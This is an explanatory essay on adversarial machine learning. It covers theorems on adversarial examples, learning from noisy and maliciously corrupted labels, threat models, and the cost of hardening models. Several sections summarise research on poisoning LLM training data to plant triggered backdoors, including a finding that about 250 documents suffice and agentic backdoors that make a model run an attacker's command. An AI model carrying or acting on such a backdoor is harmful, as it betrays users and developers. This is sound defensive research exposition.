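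They also proved that on this dataset the error rate limits how far away the errors can be, for any model. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever we choose to put the poles. Even if all of a model's errors are in a single cap around one pole, and that cap covers only 1% of the surface, its edge is close to the equator and therefore close to most other points. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate on the inner sphere puts a typical point within about 0.10 of an error. The effect depends on high dimension. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors.

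Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prove a similar result for random strings of n bits. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of such strings, an adversary who may change about 1.17√n bits can raise the error rate to 50%. That is about 117 bits in a string of 10,000. The paper counts an answer as an error if it is wrong for the altered string, even if it would be correct for the original. An attacker who has to preserve the original content might therefore be unable to use some of these errors.

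These theorems describe where errors are, but finding one may still be hard. Finding the error nearest to a given input is NP-hard in general, which means no known efficient method always works. But attackers don't need the nearest error, and following the gradient was enough to find errors on the spheres.

Defence is still possible despite the theorems. With 50 million training points, the second network learned a solution with no errors to find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also reports a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres that withstands attack. Two random points on a sphere of radius R are almost always about R√2 apart, so the classifier uses the distances between points to tell which sphere they belong to. The more obvious method of copying the label of the nearest known point fails because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to the inner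 sphere's points than to each other.

Defenders may have more room to move errors away from real images than from points on the spheres. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network with an error rate of 0.7% whose errors were on average 1.3 from a typical image. They could also construct a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. A defender could therefore, in principle, push errors on MNIST much further away without reducing the error rate. On the spheres, the theorem rules this out for models already near its limit.

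### Does the number of errors matter?

A model with a very small volume of errors can be easy to attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* includes a disagreement related to this point. Its main text argues that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of inputs "intuitively should only be easier to attack". On this view, a defence that raises the ordinary error rate has probably made the system less secure.

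Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, gives a different view in his own subsection. He says the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. For ordinary use, he considers how often users encounter an error. For security, he considers whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat reliably, and whether many models share them, because shared errors let an attacker develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

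His example is the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel value in an image by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's loss. The method produces one new image from each starting image. That new image is a single point in the space of possible images and has zero volume, so random sampling would never hit it, but most undefended models are very likely to get it wrong.

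Goodfellow would settle the trade-off between the two kinds of error by estimating how much use will be hostile. If a fraction p of inputs come from attackers, the overall error rate is

(1 − p) × (ordinary error rate) + p × (error rate under attack).

He uses a comparison from earlier work with Kannan and Kurakin, in which one defended model beat the undefended one only if p, the fraction of the time that attackers are present, was at least 7.1%. A third model came between these two on both measures and was not the best choice at any value of p. These figures hold for one specified attack, and p is hard to estimate in advance because the number of attackers may grow once they learn that an attack works.

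Each side is right about a different attacker. A large volume of errors helps even attackers who know nothing about the model. Drawing random lines across MNIST digits, for example, required no gradient. A small volume protects against those attackers but may give no protection against someone who can direct the search, as the second spheres network shows. A developer may therefore be right to accept a higher ordinary error rate in order to remove errors that are easy to compute, if her likely attackers have the model and would not be content with a random mistake.

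### Do noise and attacks expose the same errors?

Ford and colleagues argue that failures in random noise and failures under attack have a common cause. Gaussian noise adds to each number in an image an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the boundary is flat and the nearest error is at distance D. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single random number with the same standard deviation σ. It exceeds D with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. If the error rate in noise is μ, then

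D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 picture made by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean picture, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the distance is 2.33σ. The picture contains 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, from it. The 1% error rate therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy copy is.

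To see whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate for each test image, then searched for the nearest error. The results were close to the formula for most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. In one ImageNet example, a picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and their attack found one at 0.189. But when they accepted any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, which suggests that noise that mostly exposes one wrong label may give little warning of another.

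Another result does not need a flat boundary. For any model with an error rate of μ in this noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, so it doesn't settle how close the clean image is to an error, but it does mean that making a model robust on noisy images requires reducing its error rate in noise.

Training experiments also support this. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, also made models better at handling noise, and training on Gaussian noise gave moderate protection against attacks. Several published defences that later attacks had defeated did not help models handle noise either.

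The link is weaker for other changed conditions. Adversarial training reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%, and also hurt its performance in fog. On MNIST, a model with strong protection against small changes handled noise no better than before, because its boundary was not close to flat. An ImageNet model trained on Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on very noisy images, but only 10% accurate after those images went through JPEG compression, which makes a difference people can hardly see.

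Recent work supports a link between robustness to attack and robustness to Gaussian noise, but not robustness to changed conditions in general. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks with random noise injected into their internal activity. Noise modelled on the network's response to Gaussian-noised images protected against attacks about as well as noise modelled on the attacks themselves. Noise modelled on other image changes gave less protection. Robustness to changes such as rotation and motion blur largely failed to carry over to other conditions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which increasing robustness to attack can reduce robustness to distribution shift. The trade-off depends on how easily the model can separate the useful features and how strongly it relies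 on misleading correlations. The experiments use synthetic data, so the size of the effect in deployed systems is still unknown.

There is also evidence that the link is too weak to be much use as a defence. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which training on random changes improved performance under random changes but left almost no robustness in the worst case. The formula from Ford and colleagues suggests how this result and theirs can both be right. If a developer cuts the error rate in noise at σ = 0.1 from 1% to one in a million, accidental failures become ten thousand times rarer, but the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to about 0.48, so an attacker needs a change about twice as large.

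*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a similar contrast in a problem where a model predicts a number from d random features. As d grows, the penalty for being robust to most random changes shrinks to nothing, while the penalty for being robust to the worst change does not. Robustness to the worst change doesn't necessarily require more data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, if we assume nothing about the data distribution, learning to resist worst-case changes takes at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Particular distributions can still behave differently, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learning will be quick.

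A detector may be unable to tell errors under attack from errors in noise, because the two are so closely related. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues drew that conclusion for the spheres, where a typical error shows no sign of tampering. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a detector that reaches 96.43% accuracy on CIFAR pictures with Gaussian noise, and argues that it therefore responds to attacks rather than harmless noise. The two findings are compatible, since an attack method may leave traces in real photographs that errors on the spheres lack. But an attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that gets past both the detector and the classifier.

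Some researchers prefer to measure the chance of failure directly. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark, defines probabilistic robustness as the chance that a model keeps its answer when its input is changed at random. It argues that many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) draws on earlier work that places average and worst-case performance at opposite ends of one scale. A threshold on the chance of failure is sensible for a camera that has to cope with sensor noise. For the website's filter, it is sensible only while nobody is searching for errors, because an attacker who finds the one image in a million that fools the filter will keep using it instead of sending random ones.

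## Corrupted training data: chance errors and poisoning

An attacker can poison a model by corrupting the examples it learns from, without waiting to search for inputs that the finished model gets wrong. Training data also contain accidental errors. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples, shows how much of each kind of corruption a learner can tolerate. Learning can still be possible when almost half the labels are wrong at random, but an attacker who chooses the errors can keep a learner from reaching 95% accuracy by corrupting a few per cent of the examples.

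### Labels that are wrong at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who wants a rule for recognising smugglers on sight. During her training she searches every traveller and records who was smuggling, but she sometimes overlooks a stash or accuses an honest traveller. Angluin and Laird prove that if each record independently has the same probability η of carrying the wrong label, she can still learn a good rule for any η below one half. At one half, the labels are random and contain no information about who was smuggling.

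Her method is to take a finite list of candidate rules and choose the one that disagrees with the fewest records. The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, a share η of the total. A rule that misclassifies a share d of travellers disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Its expected share of disagreements is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

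Any rule with an error above ε therefore does worse than the correct rule by at least ε(1 − 2η). Noise narrows this gap but never reverses it. Detecting a gap of size s takes on the order of 1/s² records, so the number of records she needs grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 25 at 40%, and 2,500 at 49%.

The result concerns how much information the records contain. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may still take an impractical amount of computing, though Angluin and Laird give an efficient method for one important class of logical formulas. The result also requires the errors to be independent. If the official always misses contraband in one make of suitcase, more records of the same kind won't help her.

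### The same number of errors, chosen

Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a harsher model, which Leslie Valiant had introduced. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability η that an adversary supplies anything he likes instead. He knows the correct rule and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if

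η ≥ ε/(1 + ε),

however many examples it collects. For ε = 5% the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The proof works by making two different correct rules produce identical data. Suppose that in the customs office, travellers with trunks are always smugglers and travellers with backpacks never are. The official also knows that suitcases of one colour, red or blue, belong to smugglers and those of the other colour to honest travellers, but not which colour belongs to which group. Only 5% of smugglers and 5% of honest travellers carry suitcases.

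Suppose red is the smugglers' colour, and a corrupt clerk can replace one in 21 records in the smugglers' file. He makes every replacement a blue suitcase. Of 2,100 records, the 2,000 genuine ones show 1,900 trunks and 100 red suitcases, and the 100 false ones show blue suitcases. If blue were the smugglers' colour, he would insert red suitcases instead, and the file would look the same. He corrupts the honest travellers' file the same way.

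| Smugglers' file, 2,100 records | Trunks | Red suitcases | Blue suitcases | Backpacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is the smugglers' colour, 100 random label errors | 1,900 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Red is the smugglers' colour, 100 chosen errors | 1,900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Blue is the smugglers' colour, 100 chosen errors | 1,900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The official can only guess. If he guesses wrong, he misclassifies every suitcase, which gives an error of 5% on both smugglers and honest travellers. A larger file would have the same proportions. If the clerk controls more than one record in 21, he can leave some of those records alone and produce the same result.

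Random errors do much less damage because they fall mostly on backpacks, which the official has no doubt about. Red suitcases still outnumber blue by 20 to one. Even with 40% of labels wrong, red suitcases would make up 3% of the smugglers' file and blue ones 2%, so the official could still identify the right colour from a large enough file. The clerk succeeds with far fewer errors because he puts them all on cases where the two possible rules differ.

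The official can do better by tossing a coin for each suitcase. She is then wrong about half of them whichever colour the smugglers use, so her expected error is 2.5%. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for rules that use coin flips, but this result does not. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a learner for a particular class of rules that uses chance in this way and tolerates any noise rate below 2ε/(1 + 2ε), about 9.1% when ε is 5%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that the same limit can be reached for every class of rules of limited complexity, with a reasonable number of examples. Using chance can therefore nearly double the tolerable corruption, but the limit is still far below 50%.

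Learning requires more data as the noise rate approaches the limit of Kearns and Li. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner whose noise rate is Δ below that limit needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples. Moving from one percentage point below the limit to a tenth of a point multiplies that requirement by 100. Kearns and Li show that the official's original method, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements, works given enough data when the malicious rate is well below the limit, under ε/4 (1.25% in this example).

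Like other worst-case methods, this model is useful even when there is no attacker. Kearns and Li had in mind faulty hardware and unreliable communication lines, which may garble data in ways that no simple noise model describes. But accidental errors would have to fall in just the right places to do as much damage as the clerk, so a developer who faces only accidents may be able to tolerate much more corruption than the theorem suggests.

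### Does it help to hide the data?

The clerk would seem more dangerous if he could read the whole file before deciding what to change. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary chooses how to corrupt the data before the sample is drawn, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample first. Both have the same budget and may make the same kinds of change.

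Suppose the data are flips of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and the adversary may change up to half of them. An adaptive adversary changes whichever result is less common, so the learner receives all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. No single rigged coin can produce this distribution, because a coin that can land either way will sometimes give a mixture. But an oblivious adversary can produce it by choosing at random, in advance, between a coin that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1.

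Blanc and Valiant prove that an oblivious adversary who randomises in this way can closely imitate an adaptive one, as long as the learner collects more data than it needs and trains on a random part of it. The adaptive adversary sees the whole sample but doesn't know which part the learner will use. A random mixture of strategies can do no more harm than the most harmful strategy in it, so some fixed oblivious strategy is nearly as harmful as the adaptive attack. A learner that withstands every oblivious adversary can therefore also withstand adaptive ones if it trains on a random part of a larger sample.

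The precaution may require a great deal of data. If the original method needs n examples, the proof uses a number that grows as n⁴, which is a trillion when n is 1,000, ignoring constants. This is an upper bound, but some extra data is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many equally likely values a population contains, up to a million, when the adversary can delete data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about a thousand examples against an oblivious adversary and about a million against an adaptive one. They also cite a later result about a task with infinitely many possible values, for which a finite sample is enough against an oblivious adversary but not against an adaptive one.

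They conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little more robustness than publishing it. That is a fair account of what is possible with plenty of data, but a developer with less may still benefit from secrecy.

The adversary's freedom to choose which examples he corrupts can matter more than how much of the data he has seen. In the "nasty" model, unlike the malicious model, he can choose which genuine examples to replace, and Blanc reports that the lowest error a fixed yes-or-no rule can guarantee then rises from η/(1 − η) to 2η. At 5% corruption, this is an increase from about 5.3% to 10%. For example, suppose that 10% of travellers carry guitars and that either all of these travellers are smugglers or none are. Without having seen any records, the clerk could plan to relabel half of the guitar records (5% of the total), which would leave the official unable to tell which is true.

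### The 250-document experiment

These theorems concern the learner's overall error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work considered adversaries who want to raise that error rather than cause mistakes on particular inputs. An attacker who wants particular mistakes may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary test data almost never contain the trigger, so the model's measured accuracy can stay the same.

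Large language models, the basis of chatbots, learn to predict text. Their first training stage, pretraining, uses vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned data a backdoor requires in these models (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times with random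 variation, which made 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model was only meant to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

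Further tests gave the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another, they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, a later stage that adjusts a trained model using fewer examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

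### Counts and percentages

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack is more feasible than it looks from these percentages, especially for larger models, because one person could write 250 documents.

Percentages can also make an attack look harder than it is. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For documents of the average length used here, that would mean about 7,100 for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model, so larger models would be safer because the attacker would have to plant more. If the attacker needs 250 documents whatever the model's size, a larger model takes no more work to poison, and a larger collection of web text offers more places to plant them.

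The customs example suggests why clean data offer so little protection. The clerk's false records mattered because they were as numerous as the genuine records about suitcases, whatever their share of the whole file. If clean text never contains the trigger, all the evidence about what follows it comes from the attacker, however much other text the model is trained on. The attacker still needs enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour, which may be why 100 documents failed.

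A percentage is still useful for measuring general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted increasing shares of the training text and found that the models' prediction loss on clean text rose as an approximate power law in the corrupted share. The fraction of bad data is therefore the figure to estimate for accidental errors scattered through a dataset, but for backdoors it is the number of documents an attacker could plant.

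### Does the number hold for other behaviours?

Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that makes a model a helpful and harmless assistant. They also left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

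Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that 250 is a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the planted behaviour was a hidden call to a software tool. No backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned data.

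There is also evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a model that operates a computer would run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then trained the models further on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on about 93% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 13% for one with 0.6 billion. But 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the poisoned text in the 250-document experiment. The largest model's success rate was still above zero when 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, although the results for shares below 0.1% come from single training runs.

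Larger models are not always more susceptible after further training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models favour one named entity over another without a trigger. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a triggered behaviour, because ordinary examples can contradict it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

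Souly and colleagues note that the defender has the advantage of moving second. The attacker must choose documents before training, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. How much this helps depends on how thoroughly the developer inspects them. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain.

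## Threat models: whether an adversary is present and what it can do

A threat model specifies an adversary's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and budget. For example, whether anyone would plant 25,000 poisoned documents depends on what they would gain, what they know about the training data and how much they can publish. Without a threat model, the claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning, because almost any system is secure against some attackers and insecure against others.

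### The parts of a threat model

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, and a threat model as the rules of that game. An attacker with a targeted goal needs the model to give one particular wrong answer, while an attacker with an untargeted goal can use any wrong answer. For example, someone who wants a camera to identify him as a specific employee needs a targeted error, but a shoplifter who only wants to avoid being recognised can be misidentified as anyone.

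In this scheme the attacker wins by causing a labelling error, which Gilmer and colleagues accept is a simplification. If the attacker can get what he wants more easily without causing one, the game probably omits something important about the system.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and its training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. Researchers use these labels loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from published papers. One white-box attacker had the training data, while another did not. One black-box attacker had no access to similar data, while another owned trained models for the same task. The claim that a product resists "black-box attacks" therefore gives a buyer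 little information.

Attackers also differ in whether they must work with a given input or can choose or make up their own. Early research on spam distinguished a spammer who must deliver one particular message from one who is happy to get any advertisement through. The second has a much easier job, since he can drop a message that the filter catches and write another.

The attacker's permitted actions on the input depend heavily on who else will see it. Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first. A defender who moves second can collect examples of the attacker's method and train a model on them, while an attacker who moves second can design inputs around the defender's model. In spam filtering the two sides take turns for years, so a filter that stops only spammers' current tricks may still be worth having.

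### Five kinds of permitted input

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. The table goes from the most restricted attacker to the least.

| Permitted input | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | He receives an input and may make only changes that no person can detect | They found no compelling example |
| Content-preserving change | He receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
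| Non-suspicious input | He may submit anything that seems genuine to a person | A banned visitor who walks past guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | He may submit anything that carries the right sort of content or still does its job | Spam; malware |
| Unconstrained input | He may submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The pirate can alter the video only as long as his viewers, who are on his side, can still follow the fight. A man who posts an intimate photograph of a former partner is also limited in how much he can alter it. His audience is not colluding with him, but he wants them to recognise her.

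A spammer has more freedom, because any text or picture will do if it passes the filter and still advertises the product. Malware is similar, except that it has to run and do its damage rather than convey a message, so it doesn't matter what it looks like to a human reader.

The thief with a stolen phone has the most freedom. Nobody is watching, so he can hold up a mask, a photograph or something that looks nothing like a face. He still has to make a physical object that fools the sensors, a requirement that Gilmer and colleagues treat as a separate restriction. Their example, the iPhone X, measured the depth of a face as well as photographing it, but people had still fooled it.

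An attacker can move from one row to another without any change to the model. Suppose a camera looks for banned visitors at the gate of a stadium while guards watch for anyone behaving oddly. A banned visitor needs a disguise that passes for a real, uncovered face. If the stadium sends the guards home, he can wear any disguise he likes. Similarly, a hidden command to a voice assistant has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room to hear it and the device doesn't announce what it is about to do. The designer can spoil that attack by making the device announce its actions, without changing the speech recognition model.

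### The stop sign, from the attacker's side

Suppose someone wants driverless cars to crash at a particular junction. He could design a subtle sticker that makes a vision model misread the stop sign. It would have to work from several distances and angles, in sun and rain, and after the car's software has resized the image. He would probably develop it on a model of his own, and it might fail on the one in the car. He could instead cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down.

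Pushing a stop sign over is much easier than designing an adversarial sticker for it, and Gilmer and colleagues count this attack as 100% successful at "tricking" the model. An attacker who only wants to cause a crash would have little reason to start with the sticker.

The carmaker has to deal with fallen signs whether or not an adversary pushed them over, and a perfect sign classifier wouldn't help with that. Real classifiers also miss some signs that are in plain view. The car therefore needs another way to approach a junction safely, such as a map of where it must stop or a rule to slow down when other traffic may cross.

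A sticker on a sign could be more dangerous than a fallen sign. A fallen sign also endangers human drivers, so somebody is likely to report it, whereas a sticker that affects only machines might stay up for weeks. The sticker also gives the car false information, which may be worse than none. A car that slows down at an unmarked junction might drive straight through one where it mistakenly detects a speed-limit sign. These are good reasons to test a car with misleading signs, including crude ones. But they don't show that a misleading sign has to look normal to a person, or that a classifier that resists tiny changes is a substitute for a car that can drive safely when the sign is missing.

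Other popular examples have the same weakness. Researchers have suggested that a driver might make subtle changes to a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But a person may review the photograph, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that the driver would do better to use something that also fools the reviewer, such as simulated mud. Researchers have also suggested altering a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank clerk who compared the cheque with the recorded amount would reverse the transaction, so conventional forgery looks more promising.

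### Digits with altered backgrounds

In the tests on handwritten digits mentioned earlier, a defence built for one row of the table faced an attacker from another. Nobody had broken the defence under the rules it was designed for, which let an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues asked how well it would work against the man with the photograph, who only has to keep the content recognisable. They approximated this condition by requiring that a person could still read the original digit.

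The foreground consisted of every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of one that bright. An attack that changed only the background pixels reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

Raising the limit of 0.3 would not repair the defence. By the usual measures of distance, a limit large enough to include the altered images would also include images of other digits. A model that gave the same answer for every image within that limit would have to classify some clear sevens as threes. The defender needs a rule about which changes preserve the digit, and a limit on distance can't express it.

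The random lines took a median of six tries to produce an error. If every line were equally likely to succeed, each would have about a one in eight or nine chance, though this is only a rough guide because some digits are surely easier to spoil than others. An attacker with unlimited tries would soon succeed. A website that banned him after one failure would stop him most of the time, even with the same model and the same lines. The number of queries allowed can matter as much as the quality of the classifier.

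### Small changes as basic science

Researchers have spent much effort on tiny changes, even though so few attackers need them. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, writes in a footnote that this work is useful basic research when it reveals how deep networks function or fail, and that it may matter for security later.

The history partly supports him. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed small changes as a toy problem because they made evaluation easy. An image sufficiently similar to a labelled one should have the same label, so nobody has to label it again. They hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 it had not. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best methods more or less optimised the toy measure directly, and their protection did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

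Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, defend the research on similar grounds. They think it would be worth doing even if nobody ever attacked a real system, because it examines what models learn and why, and whether users should trust models that such innocuous changes can disrupt. But they do not expect it to help deployed systems much.

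It seems fair to study an idealized problem as basic science without claiming that the results make real systems more secure. A paper is misleading when it studies such a problem but justifies the work on security grounds.

### How many attacks justify a hardened model?

A hardened model, one that its developer has trained to resist attack, often makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow's formula for the overall error rate shows how common attacks must be to justify one. Let p again be the fraction of inputs that come from attackers. Write e₀ for the standard model's error rate on ordinary inputs and a₀ for its error rate under attack, and e₁ and a₁ for the same two rates in the hardened model. The two models make equally many errors overall when

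(1 − p)e₀ + pa₀ = (1 − p)e₁ + pa₁.

Moving the ordinary errors to one side and the errors under attack to the other gives

(1 − p)(e₁ − e₀) = p(a₀ − a₁).

The left side is what hardening costs on ordinary inputs, and the right side is what it saves on attacks. Solving for p gives the break-even frequency,

p* = (e₁ − e₀) / [(e₁ − e₀) + (a₀ − a₁)].

Suppose the standard model errs on 4% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacks, and the hardened one on 10% and 50%. Hardening adds 6 percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes 45 points under attack, so the break-even attack frequency p* is 6/(6 + 45), or about 12%. If 5% of inputs are attacks, the standard model has the lower overall error rate, 8.6% against 12%. If 20% are attacks, the hardened model does, with 18% against 22.2%. The 7.1% threshold that Goodfellow cited is a break-even frequency of this kind.

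This formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the term a₀ − a₁ in the denominator becomes k(a₀ − a₁). With k = 10, the threshold in the example drops from 12% to 1.3%. Raff and colleagues give the case of a bank's loan model. Customers who receive a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court may make them, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. Unequal weights can also favour the standard model. Losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than seeing one more advertisement, so a hardened spam filter that blocks more legitimate mail may do more harm than the spam would.

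Raff and colleagues derive a simpler version by assuming that every attack on the standard model succeeds and that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. If A is the standard model's accuracy and z is the accuracy lost by hardening, the threshold share of hostile inputs is p* = z/A. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% hostile inputs, hardening raises overall accuracy only if the new model is more than 94.05% accurate, a loss of less than one point. These assumptions favor the hardened model, so a proposal that fails this test would usually fail a more realistic one.

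Training costs make hardening even harder to justify. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training a conventional model at $40,000 to $100,000 and say that a robust one can easily need 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If robust training costs an extra $4 million, each error costs $1, standard accuracy is 95%, hardening lowers that accuracy by two points, and 5% of inputs are hostile, then hardening saves 2.75 cents per prediction. The company needs about 145 million predictions to recover the $4 million. A large email provider might make that many very quickly, but a hospital never would.

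They conclude that most companies should not build robust models now. The arithmetic supports this where attacks are rare and cost the company little. But they are mistaken in one supporting remark, that hardening helps most when the standard model is least accurate. In their own formula the tolerable loss is Ap, which grows with accuracy because an attacker can do less damage to a model that is already often wrong.

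### Attackers respond to the defence

The formula treats p as independent of the model, but attackers decide whether to attack based partly on the model they face.

Suppose that each attempt costs an attacker $1 and each success earns him $1.50. He makes an average of about 43 cents per attempt against the standard model, which fails on 95% of attacks, but loses 25 cents against the hardened model, which fails on half of them. If he can work this out, he will stop attacking the hardened model. The fair comparison is then between a standard model with attackers and a hardened model without them. With no attacks, the hardened model's error is 10%, and the standard model reaches that level when 6.6% of its inputs are hostile. Hardening is therefore worth considering when hostile inputs are about half as frequent as the original formula required.

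Determined attackers can respond to a hardened filter by sending more messages. If a spammer needs one message to get through and each try independently has a 50% chance, he will need two tries on average, compared with about one before the filter was hardened. The filter then receives almost twice as many hostile messages from him and still lets one through.

A low p today may also just mean that nobody has found a worthwhile attack yet, or that attackers still have easier routes. Raff and colleagues observe that if a company keeps improving its ordinary security and its models, attacking the model itself will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore want even companies that don't need robustness yet to include it in their long-term plans, and they want governments, banks and firms whose models other companies build on to make it a primary concern now.

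They suggest that a company audit a random sample of its model's predictions to put an upper bound on p. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs include no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of its inputs over that period. This works only if the auditors can recognise an attack, and the bound doesn't apply to later periods.

### What real attackers do

The best-known study of how attackers behave began at a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for web pages imitating banks and other trusted sites to steal passwords.

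In that month, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues found low-effort tricks that people have known for decades in a small number of the others, and they found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

Most of these failures look like distribution shift, and as with distribution shift, newer training data may help with many of them. But they are security problems under the definition used here, because the pages came from criminals who wanted them to get through. This is true even when the criminal had never heard of the detector and merely designed a new page.

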